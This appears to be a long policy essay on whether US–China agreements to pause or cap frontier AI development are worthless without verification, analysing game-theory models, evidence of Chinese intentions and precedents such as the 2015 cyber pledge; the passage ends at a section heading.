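# Are AI restraint agreements worthless if compliance cannot be verified?

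## What the claim says and who makes it

An AI restraint agreement is a deal between states to stop or limit the development of the most capable AI systems. Supporters fear that such systems will become hard to control, or easy to use in attacks, before anyone has learned to make them safe. Opponents in the United States often argue that the Chinese government would sign and then carry on in secret, so that only the Americans stopped. They conclude that the agreement would be worthless because nobody could check compliance.

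Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the strongest recent version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July 2026. They write that China wants international limits on AI because "Beijing intends to cheat". Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty, "more or less", because American courts and agencies would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They find the same pattern in Germany's conduct under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control. China also trails the United States in foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents) and in the hardware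 that runs them, so it gains from anything that slows the United States while China speeds up. On this view, a mutual pause would in practice restrain only the United States.

Dodge and Hochberg also don't think inspectors could solve the problem, and they call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. The same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find no change in any inventory. They add that nobody can usefully inspect or limit the things the United States and China really compete over, which are computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity. They argue instead for a policy that doesn't require China's agreement, in which the United States would deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent, and develop its own AI as fast as it can.

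The legal-brief example supports this argument less than it seems to, because it shows how hard it would be to police what people do with a model, whereas enforcing a pause on building new models would require finding out whether a large development project is under way. Dodge and Hochberg's case against a treaty is also in some tension with their own proposal. They cite chip smuggling through Singapore, and Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services, as signs that nobody could enforce a treaty. Yet they believe that better policing of the same chips could preserve the Western advantage for as long as ten years. They have a partial reply, since a government can block exports at its own border without seeing inside China. But the more successfully it tracks and withholds chips, the fewer a secret Chinese project would have.

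### The terms of the argument

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Developers train these models by running enormous amounts of data through them and adjusting them along the way. Both training and inference, the everyday use of a finished model, require compute, which means chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. A pause stops the development of models beyond the present frontier. A cap allows development up to an agreed limit, for instance on the compute used in a single training run or on how quickly stronger models follow one another. The difference matters to a country that is behind, because under a cap set above its present level it can catch up without breaking the agreement, and even the best inspectors would find no violation.

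The main proposals of 2026 differ in what they would limit. The pause that the blogger Scott Alexander defends in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* would slow or stop the training of new models in both countries but let people keep using existing ones. Fuller treaty drafts would also locate and monitor AI chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a milder proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that it is, and he says that this "pacing" does not mean halting training.

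Verification is checking whether each side keeps the agreement, using methods the parties accept or possess. An agreement is unverified if it lacks arrangements for checking, and unverifiable if nobody could detect important breaches in time to matter. Satellites, spies and defectors may reveal breaches even without inspectors, so an agreement with no inspection clause is not necessarily unverifiable. The honest party is the side that keeps the agreement whether or not the other does. Most American writers assume this is the United States.

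### Five assumptions

To get from "nobody can check" to "worthless" takes more than the one premise about checking. Five assumptions have to hold:

1. The rival prefers to cheat. The mere ability to cheat is not enough. The rival's leaders must expect to do better by continuing in secret than by stopping along with everyone else. Dodge and Hochberg infer this from China's record under trade agreements and from the clash between Chinese and American aims.

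2. The rival could cheat without the other side catching it in time. "In time" refers to the response window, the period between the start of a secret advance and the moment when responding no longer helps. Discovery after two months and discovery after two years are very different things, and discovery helps only a government that is prepared to act on it.

3. A secret project would achieve something that matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei's position, asks what a "lead in AI" consists of. A higher score on a test changes little. A cyber weapon that the other side can neither detect nor recover from changes a great deal, provided that it works outside the laboratory, at scale, and for longer than it takes the other side to build a defence.

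4. The honest party loses by complying. The comparison here is with a world without the deal, in which the rival would also be racing, and in the open. The loss therefore depends on how much ground the honest party gives up by stopping and on how far ahead it was at the start.

5. No other benefit makes up for this. Even a deal that the rival breaks in secret might slow its open projects. It might also give safety researchers time, or spare the honest party an accident with its own systems.

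Dodge and Hochberg focus mostly on China's intentions, the difficulty of checking compliance, and the fact that American law would bind only one side. They say little about how far a secret project could get. Their remark that China is behind in models and hardware weakens their case, since a programme that trails while using all its resources openly is unlikely to move faster in secret. Even a slow project could catch up, though, if the United States stopped for long enough.

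The number of assumptions affects how probable the claim is. If an adviser considers each of the five 80% likely and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%. They are probably not independent, because a government that expects to escape detection is also more likely to want to cheat, and that raises the figure. Even a one-in-three chance would be worrying if the loss were very large. The calculation shows only that someone can find every assumption plausible and still not be justified in feeling confident about the conclusion.

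### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People who argue that cheating would ruin a deal may mean that the deal is no better than no deal, which is the only reading that makes "worthless" literally accurate. In that case, the rival does what it would have done anyway, and the honest party gives up nothing important, perhaps because the terms are loose. Signing wastes some diplomatic effort but does no other harm.

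Or they may mean that the deal is worse than none, because the honest party stops and the rival does not. A government that believes this should refuse to sign even if signing takes no effort. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the honest party loses by complying. Without that assumption, the argument supports only the conclusion that the deal is wasted effort. Dodge and Hochberg draw both conclusions in one sentence, calling international frameworks "a diversion at best" and in reality "an attack vector". The rest of what they write supports the harsher reading.

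Another position is that a deal is acceptable only if the parties can verify it, which leaves open whether any deal is acceptable. Someone who holds this position will fund research on monitoring data centres and send negotiators to Beijing, while someone who thinks any deal is a trap will spend the same money on developing AI faster. Holding this position also means believing that adequate checking is possible and that a deal with adequate checking would be worth having. Dodge and Hochberg deny that checking is possible.

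The policy analyst Dean Ball doubts whether even a well-verified deal would be worth having. In questions to pause advocates, which the blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *A bilateral AI pause?*, he asks what would have to be true before the pause ended, and who would decide if the American and Chinese governments disagreed. He also asks whether Washington would need capital controls to keep American investors from funding data centres in third countries, or have to revoke the passports of researchers who wanted to work abroad. Ball points out that such measures are common in autocracies. These concerns might well be reasons to refuse a pause, and they would apply just as much if China complied fully.

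### Who holds which position

Amodei is the most prominent defender of the view that AI restraint should be conditional on verification. In a post on 6 December 2026, quoted at length in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally. But if there were "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", Amodei wrote, "then yes, we should do it". Amodei thought such a pause very unlikely, and a lasting one even less likely, but added that "we should try". It would allow at least an extra year or two for safety research, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

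That answer is slightly at odds with what Amodei had written a month earlier. In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that developers can build AI safely. A verified global pause would remove only the first of these reasons. Perhaps the November essay was about the world as it is and the December post about a hypothetical one. Either way, Amodei is not campaigning for a pause. The November essay proposes American legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

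Amodei does not make Chinese compliance a condition of that milder programme. The September essay allows democracies to slow down on their own, provided the slowdown is "limited by the lead" that their companies hold over Chinese projects, a phrase that Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If they slow by more than the lead, the Chinese projects pull ahead. The rule implies that the honest party's loss is a matter of degree. A country that is a year ahead can give up six months without falling behind, even if its rival gives up nothing. In the December post, Amodei described an outcome he thought more realistic than a pause, and very little of it depends on China keeping a promise. Export controls and better laboratory security would hold China back enough for democracies to slow down too, while China would slow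 a little for domestic reasons and the two sides would negotiate on narrow matters such as incident hotlines.

Staff of the leading AI companies had taken a similar position in July. In a joint statement, they asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools that would let the world "pace" AI. Fortune (2026) noted that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told the magazine that "they don't want a pause".

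President Trump rejects the whole campaign for an AI slowdown and gives China as the reason. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that, within days of Amodei's September essay, Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China. Chinese state media called it American containment. In December, The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) gave the same reason for Trump's refusal, that restrictions would give China an edge. The reports do not show Trump weighing a deal that binds both countries, so they do not establish that he thinks such a deal would be worse than none. Most of what Amodei proposed in September would have bound only companies in democracies, and Trump's objection to that does not depend on anyone cheating. The administration does not refuse every arrangement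 with Beijing, since Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Scott Alexander complains that opponents of an AI pause respond to proposals for a mutual pause as if they were proposals for a unilateral one. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a comic dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, enforceable pause with China and an opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would be madness. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause", the supporter protests, and gives examples. The activist group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China must also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the goal is not to have one country stop and fall behind. David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, describes the United States and China agreeing to a conditional pause together. Less famous supporters of a slowdown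 say the same. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast, then explains to readers who share that view why a slowdown by one country would not work.

A possible exception is the ban on artificial superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have proposed in Congress. Amodei opposed the ban in a September television interview, which 龙 summarised for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. An act of Congress cannot bind a laboratory in China, so without a treaty the ban would come close to the unilateral halt that critics describe.

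Alexander is right about the critics who never consider a mutual deal. Dodge and Hochberg do consider one, and argue that it would become one-sided after the signing. The supporter in the dialogue accepts that this deserves an answer, and lists the possibility that China would agree and then "secretly defect" among the good reasons to worry. The proposed answer is that light monitoring of data centres on both sides could be less intrusive than nuclear inspections have been. That would be enough only if the monitoring changed what a government expects to gain by cheating.

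## Writing down the payoffs: when is secret cheating the best move?

A government's expected gain from cheating depends on how much it values four outcomes: both sides pause, both race, it advances while the other side waits, or it waits while the other side advances. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, give each outcome a number called a payoff, which is higher when the outcome is better for that side.

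In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI pause as a game of this kind. Two governments have agreed to pause, and each then chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to comply or to advance in secret.

### The four payoffs

| Payoff | What happens | Formula | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (cooperation) | Both sides pause | (1 − p₀)(Y + ½Z) − d | 2.5 |
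| T (unanswered breakout) | This side advances while the other waits | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 3.2 |
| R (contested race) | Both sides advance | (1 − p₂)(Y + ½Z) − c | 1.0 |
| S (waiting) | This side waits while the other advances | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.6 |

Y is the value a country places on surviving without any power over its rival, and Z is the additional value of strategic control. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both advance. A country that advances alone takes all of it if its rival does not respond. A catastrophe would wipe out Y and Z for both countries. Its probability is p₀ if neither advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do. Developing AI costs c and pausing costs d.

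In the baseline, Gan sets Y at 1, Z at 4, the three risks at 10%, 20% and 40%, and the costs at 0.8 and 0.2. If both countries pause, each has a 90% chance of keeping 1 plus half of 4, less a cost of 0.2, so C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that breaks out alone has an 80% chance of keeping the full 5, less a cost of 0.8, so T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. In a contested race, R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. A country that waits while its rival advances has no share of control, so S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

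All these inputs are illustrative, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z. An adviser can use the inputs to find out which beliefs a conclusion depends on, but not to predict what China will do.

With the United States and China as the two players, the game looks like this, with the American payoff first in each cell:

| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
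| **United States advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Suppose neither side could detect a secret advance. If the United States pauses, China gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the United States advances, China gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Cheating is therefore China's best move whatever the United States does, and the same holds for the United States. Both advance and get 1.0 each, although both would have preferred the 2.5 of a mutual pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

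The claim that a rival would cheat on an unverifiable deal is true in this game. An honest party that kept waiting would get 0.6, less than it would get from an open race.

The table shows two reasons to cheat. One is greed, because a country gains 0.7 by breaking out while the other side waits. The other is fear, because a country loses 0.4 if it waits while the other side breaks out. Fear can start a race even between governments that want only safety. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, known as the security dilemma, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that the policies that make one state more secure tend to make others less so. If China kept a reserve data centre in case the Americans cheated, the Americans would have a reason to build one too.

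Jervis uses the prisoner's dilemma to show that cooperation is more likely when each side gains little by exploiting the other (a low T in Gan's notation) and loses little by being exploited (a high S). It is also more likely when mutual restraint is very good (a high C), mutual racing is very bad (a low R), and each side expects the other to cooperate. Better inspections would affect some of these conditions, but others depend on the technology itself, above all on how dangerous it would be to advance alone.

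### What happens if a secret advance is more dangerous

The calculations that follow are this report's own and put other values into Gan's formulas. The first varies the risk of catastrophe when one country advances alone. At the baseline risk of 20%, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2. The breakout's value falls as the risk rises, and at 34% it equals the 2.5 of a mutual pause (0.66 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.5). Above 34%, a government that trusts its rival to comply does better by complying too.

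At 40%, T is 2.2 and S is 0.4, while C and R stay at 2.5 and 1.0. This makes it an assurance game, in which each side prefers to keep the deal if it expects the other to keep it, and to race otherwise. Other writers call it a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

Compliance is still not guaranteed. If the other side complies, a country gains 0.3 by complying too (2.5 instead of 2.2). If the other side cheats, the country loses 0.6 by complying (0.4 instead of 1.0). Since the possible loss is twice the possible gain, it should comply only if it thinks the other side is at least two-thirds likely to comply. Just above the 34% line, at a risk of 35%, it would need to be about 92% sure. The greater danger has removed the incentive to cheat on a rival that complies, but it has also made complying alone more harmful, because the country that waits is exposed to its rival's accident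 as well.

This result is also limited because Gan's model caps the risk from one secret project at the risk from two countries racing in the open, which is 40% here. Someone who thinks a lone project would be much safer than a race, because nobody is chasing it, will find it hard to put its risk above 34%. If both risks were 50%, a one-in-three chance that the rival would comply would be enough.

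The size of the prize matters as much as the risk. Gan assumes that an unanswered breakout wins all the control. If it won only three quarters and left the rest to the side that waited, it would be worth 2.4 at the original 20% risk, and cheating would no longer be the better move. Cheating is better only if the breakout wins more than about 78% of the control. Gan's own simulation gives some reason to doubt that it would win everything. A trailing country that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. A breakout would therefore win full control only if a temporary lead were very valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it as a weapon before the pause ends.

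Some kinds of danger do not discourage cheating. Suppose that a lone advance still carries a 20% risk but an open race carries 60%. A race is then worth only 0.4, less than the 0.6 from waiting. An honest party that caught its rival cheating would rather wait than race, and a rival that knew this could cheat without fearing a response. Game theorists call this situation chicken. Gan finds the same problem with the much higher risks of the paper's background scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At the start of the pause, the leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible.

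### Which game describes AI?

People who think a treaty is hopeless usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, even if they don't call it that. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a blog post by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "breakout" is too easy, because falling a few months behind could be permanent. The commentator Hunter Ash argued that a government would have reason to hold back only if it put the chance of doom well above 50%. Ash thinks AI differs from nuclear weapons because building it and firing it are the same act, so the loser never gets to retaliate.

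The post's reply is a model in which a country that builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every kind of thinking) either controls it and wins, or loses control and everyone is doomed. If nobody builds it, nothing happens. If doom is k times as bad as victory is good, a country building alone breaks even when the risk of losing control is 1/(1 + k). Above that risk, cheating on a rival that complies is no longer the better move, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm of losing the race does not affect the threshold, because a country that expects its rival to comply does not expect to lose.

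Gan's 34% comes from the same formula with a different ratio. In Gan's baseline, a safe victory is 1.7 better than a mutual pause and catastrophe is 3.3 worse, so catastrophe is only about twice as bad as victory is good. Most of the disagreement between Ash and the post is about this ratio, and game theory can't settle it. One reader of the post objected that victory might be as good as doom is bad, and that an ageing leader could see fast progress as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. The post's author doubted that heads of government think in those terms.

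Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach the assurance game by a different argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and argue that this would make the race dangerous in three ways. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be an equally grave threat to its makers if they lost control of it. And the few people in charge of it would have power over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies, which could end liberal democracy in the United States. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a problem of trust, and that each would hold back if it believed the other would.

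In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read by the usual convention, their printed table swaps the last two payoffs, which would contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a country should comply even if it thinks there is only an 11% chance that its rival will. They infer that even very imperfect verification could be good enough. But they also imagine an American government that sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China will build it if America doesn't. It regards losing control and being at China's mercy as equally bad, so it builds. That government would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too.

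The weak point in this argument is the step from a dangerous race to a problem of trust. Gan's baseline race has a 40% chance of catastrophe, yet the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The type of game depends on whether a *lone secret* advance endangers the country making it, and Katzke and Futerman's three dangers do not apply equally to that case. Loss of control remains a danger, at least in part, although a project with no open competitor could take more care. A rival would attack the project only if it found out about it, though Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project of the necessary size. The end of liberal democracy would be no loss to a ruling party that already governs without it, though its leaders might fear whoever ran the project.

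Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to agree in 2029 not to race, to pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and to restart in 2040. Its critics argue that fear will lead both governments to agree on a lower cap but won't stop them from cheating, because each will still gain by going slightly past it. The argument holds for small breaches. If negotiators have put the cap where the benefits of more capable AI just balance the dangers, one further step does hardly any shared harm, while the cheater gains some power over its rival. Defenders answer that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them, which is true but doesn't show that the incentive to cheat is absent.

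A small breach does little damage, however. Suppose, again with invented inputs in Gan's formulas, that a cheater slightly exceeds the cap, raising its share of control from 50% to 55% and the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 11%, at a cost of 0.3. It would get about 2.55 instead of 2.5, so cheating is the better move. The honest party would get 2.29, still more than twice the value of an open race. The objection is a good reason to expect some cheating near the cap, but it doesn't follow that the whole agreement fails.

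*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, allows for both games in one model. It compares what a country gains by rushing with the shared cost of a rushed project. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The gain from rushing is (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of getting there first, B the value of coming second, and x the chance that the slower country wins anyway. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds the shared cost, and an assurance game if the cost is higher. If the difference between first and second place is 10, the gain from rushing is 3 when the slower country has a 20% chance of winning and 1 when it has a 40% chance. Anything that slows a secret project raises the other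 country's chance of winning, which weakens the motive for starting one.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which each country sabotages the other. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) doubts that there is an arms race at all, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country.

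This analysis relies on tables with two players and two choices, and Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Real governments make these choices repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version, in which restraint can last if a decisive breakthrough is unlikely in any one round and the careful approach has high payoffs in the meantime. A cheater then risks losing future cooperation, but only if the other side notices the cheating.

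### The rival's payoffs may be different

The two countries can have different incentives to cheat. Suppose the United States would have 60% of control whenever the two sides share it, and China 40%. In Gan's formulas, China then gains 1.06 from an unanswered breakout and the United States only 0.34, because China has less to lose by ending the arrangement. The United States would stop wanting to cheat once the risk of a lone advance passed about 27%, and China once it passed about 41%. At a risk of 35%, the United States would prefer to comply if it trusted China to do the same, but China would prefer to cheat even if the United States complied. Without detection, both would end up racing.

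Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar case and call it "subversion". A country that is well ahead pauses because it expects to win anyway and fears an accident, while the country behind races because the pause is its best chance to catch up. This can happen even when both are equally afraid. Suppose that, in their model, the winner takes the whole prize, technical uncertainty is low, one side has a moderate lead (0.2 in the model's units), and both governments think losing control would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. By the formulas in the paper's appendix, the leader then does best to pause whatever the other side does, and the country behind does best to race in response. The country behind would join the pause only if it thought losing control would be about 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

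Dodge and Hochberg fear this pattern. But the model does not represent a complete halt well, because in it a country that "pauses" chooses maximum safety and stays in the contest. In the example above, the pausing leader still has a 62% chance of reaching superintelligence first.

People also assume that a rival shares their own estimate of the danger. An American adviser who thinks a secret project would have a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe may conclude that nobody sane would start one. But if Chinese leaders put the risk at 20%, they will value a breakout at 3.2, and the adviser's opinion will not restrain them, even if it is correct. Conversely, an official who considers the danger imaginary will expect Beijing to see only the prize and will predict that it will cheat, even though its leaders may be frightened.

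Supporters of an assurance game have this problem too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that cooperation with China should be possible given what Western AI executives believe. Several of these executives take the risk of doom seriously, but they do not decide for Beijing. The post mentions that Xi Jinping has spoken of "loss of control" risks, but acknowledges that an outsider can hardly tell what to make of it. Roussel and colleagues recognise that governments act on the danger they perceive, and argue that this perception is growing. Most of their evidence comes from American polls, open letters by Western researchers and safety institutes founded in London and Washington, so it provides little information about the people who would have to approve a secret Chinese project.

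## Judging whether the rival means to cheat

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can observe whether it would approve a secret AI project, and the leaders may not have decided yet. An adviser has to infer their intentions from what they say, how well they kept earlier promises, how they behave now, and whether they take steps that a government planning to cheat would avoid.

Official statements are the weakest evidence of whether a rival means to cheat. In his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays safe and controllable, according to 钟 (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists, treats the event as Beijing's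 chance to promote its own model of global AI development. Leaders would talk like this whether they meant to keep a treaty or wanted to look responsible while breaking it.

A government's present conduct is easy to misread. China is developing AI as fast as its chips allow, but neither it nor the United States has promised to do otherwise. Racing without a deal shows only that a government prefers racing to stopping alone. It would have that preference in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, so an adviser can't infer from its racing which game the government thinks it is in.

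Whether a government kept its earlier promises is better evidence, although one that kept easy promises may still break a difficult one. The most informative and rarest evidence is a major sacrifice that makes cheating harder.

### What a signature is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 50% chance that China is honest, meaning it would keep the agreement it is about to sign. Evidence should change that figure only if an honest state is more or less likely to produce it than a dishonest one. The probabilities below are invented.

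| What China does | Chance if honest | Chance if dishonest | Revised chance that it is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, when both kinds of state would | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Signs, when a cheat would be keener | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| Accepts meters on its largest data centres | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Refuses the meters | 40% | 90% | 31% |

If honest states and cheats would both sign an agreement, a signature is no evidence of which kind the rival is. If a cheat would be keener to sign, because it expects to gain while the other side stands still, the signature is weak evidence that the rival means to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg reason this way when they treat China's enthusiasm for international AI rules as a warning. Vague joint statements are even less informative than signatures, since they commit nobody to anything. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed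 on "joint guardrails" for AI, but the blogger jacquesthibs points out in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

The meters are different because an honest state is six times as likely as a dishonest one to accept them. Starting from a 50% chance that the state is honest, there is a 30% chance that it is honest and accepts (50% × 60%) and a 5% chance that it is dishonest and accepts (50% × 10%). If it accepts, the chance that it is honest rises to 30/35, or 86%. An adviser who started with only a 20% chance that China was honest would end at 60%. Refusal lowers the estimate less than acceptance raises it, because an honest government might also refuse for fear that inspectors would steal its designs or learn where to aim missiles.

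A step is good evidence of honest intent if a cheat would lose much more by taking it than an honest government would. The total loss matters less. Scrapping a data centre is expensive, but a government with a hidden one could still do it. Letting inspectors trace every chip it has bought might do little harm to an honest government but be disastrous for one with chips to hide. The political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) applies this reasoning to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which a government planning to invade the West would hardly have done. But the Soviet Union was still running a secret biological weapons programme at the time, so a convincing step in one field can be a poor guide to a government's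 intentions in another.

Neither China nor the United States has taken a comparable step on AI. China's main initiative, the World AI Cooperation Organization that Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025, would be based in Shanghai and would require China to give up very little.

### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

The closest precedent for an AI deal with China is probably a promise about hacking. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama announced that neither government would carry out or "knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets over computer networks to give its own companies a commercial advantage. They also set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline, but did not provide for inspections. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, so either government could still hack the other's ministries and weapons laboratories without violating it.

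The early evidence was mixed. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported within a month that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven technology and pharmaceutical companies, starting the day after the announcement. But in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), another security company, FireEye, reported a longer decline in break-ins by 72 groups it believed to be based in China. They were breaking into about 60 networks a month in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016.

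In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well outside the terms of its 2015 pledge, but acknowledged that attacks had fallen dramatically after China made it. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general said that the hacking broke the pledge. Beijing called the charges a fabrication.

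The pledge may deserve only part of the credit for the fall, since FireEye's count began to drop in the middle of 2014, a year before Xi and Obama spoke. The company suggested several causes: Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under tighter control, researchers had exposed Chinese operations in embarrassing detail, and the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014. The Obama administration was also preparing sanctions in the weeks before the summit. On this reading, Xi promised something that was already happening, partly to avoid sanctions.

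Detected theft may also have fallen partly because the hackers got better at hiding. Much of the hacking moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were more careful, and FireEye could count only the intrusions it found. The two explanations could both be true, and nobody outside the Chinese services can say how much each contributed.

The pledge is stronger evidence for the hawks than most of what Dodge and Hochberg cite, although they don't mention it. China itself made the promise, about a technology fairly similar to AI, and according to the United States broke it within about three years. China also stood to gain far less from breaking it than it would from a lead in superintelligence. An adviser should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of lasting compliance.

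But the case suggests that an agreement can change behavior even without inspectors. China seems to have stolen less while it thought that theft would bring sanctions, and outsiders caught it when it began stealing more again. Hacking is also easier to resume than frontier AI development. A contractor can break into a company one week and deny it the next, and officials can let the number of break-ins rise without anyone deciding to abandon the pledge, while a secret AI project of any size would need somebody senior to give it chips and electricity.

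### Trade promises and copied models

Dodge and Hochberg write that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid their obligations. As an example, they cite an article about the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telecoms equipment. A clearer case is the trade deal of January 2020, in which China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a research organisation in Washington, calculated that China bought none of the extra. The pandemic was one reason for the shortfall.

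But anyone could follow that breach in the monthly customs figures. It suggests that Beijing will neglect a promise when it expects the penalty to be small, which is a reason to write penalties into an AI deal. It is weaker evidence of whether Beijing would run an elaborate deception. The record is also less uniform than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. After China lost a World Trade Organization case over its limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, it dropped the quotas at the start of 2015.

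The newest accusation concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Dodge and Hochberg had written in July that DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models, although their developers prohibited it. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July.

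If the accusation is true, Chinese companies broke rules that American companies wrote, and the Chinese government, which had not signed anything, declined to stop them. People who ignore a competitor's terms of service may still honour a contract of their own, and a government may feel some duty to enforce a treaty even if it feels none to enforce American companies' rules. An honest China that badly wanted to catch up might tolerate distillation almost as readily as a dishonest one, so the accusation should only slightly raise the estimated chance that China means to cheat.

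The evidence is more informative about China's motive and skill than about whether it intends to cheat. Beijing evidently cares enough about catching up to annoy Washington, and Chinese companies are good at obtaining what Americans try to withhold. Both would matter if Beijing did decide to cheat.

Spying is also weak evidence that a rival means to cheat. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. About four of the intrusions succeeded. Dodge and Hochberg contrast this with Li Qiang's offer, a few months earlier, to help design global AI governance. The charge of hypocrisy is reasonable, but great powers routinely spy on one another while keeping their treaties. The campaign would have broken the 2015 US–China pledge against commercial cyber-theft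 only if its purpose was to help Chinese companies.

Dodge and Hochberg also predict that China will join an AI agreement only if its leaders expect a comparative advantage from it. That may well be right, but governments can comply with an agreement because they find it advantageous, so the prediction doesn't show that China intends to cheat.

### Chinese reactions to a slowdown

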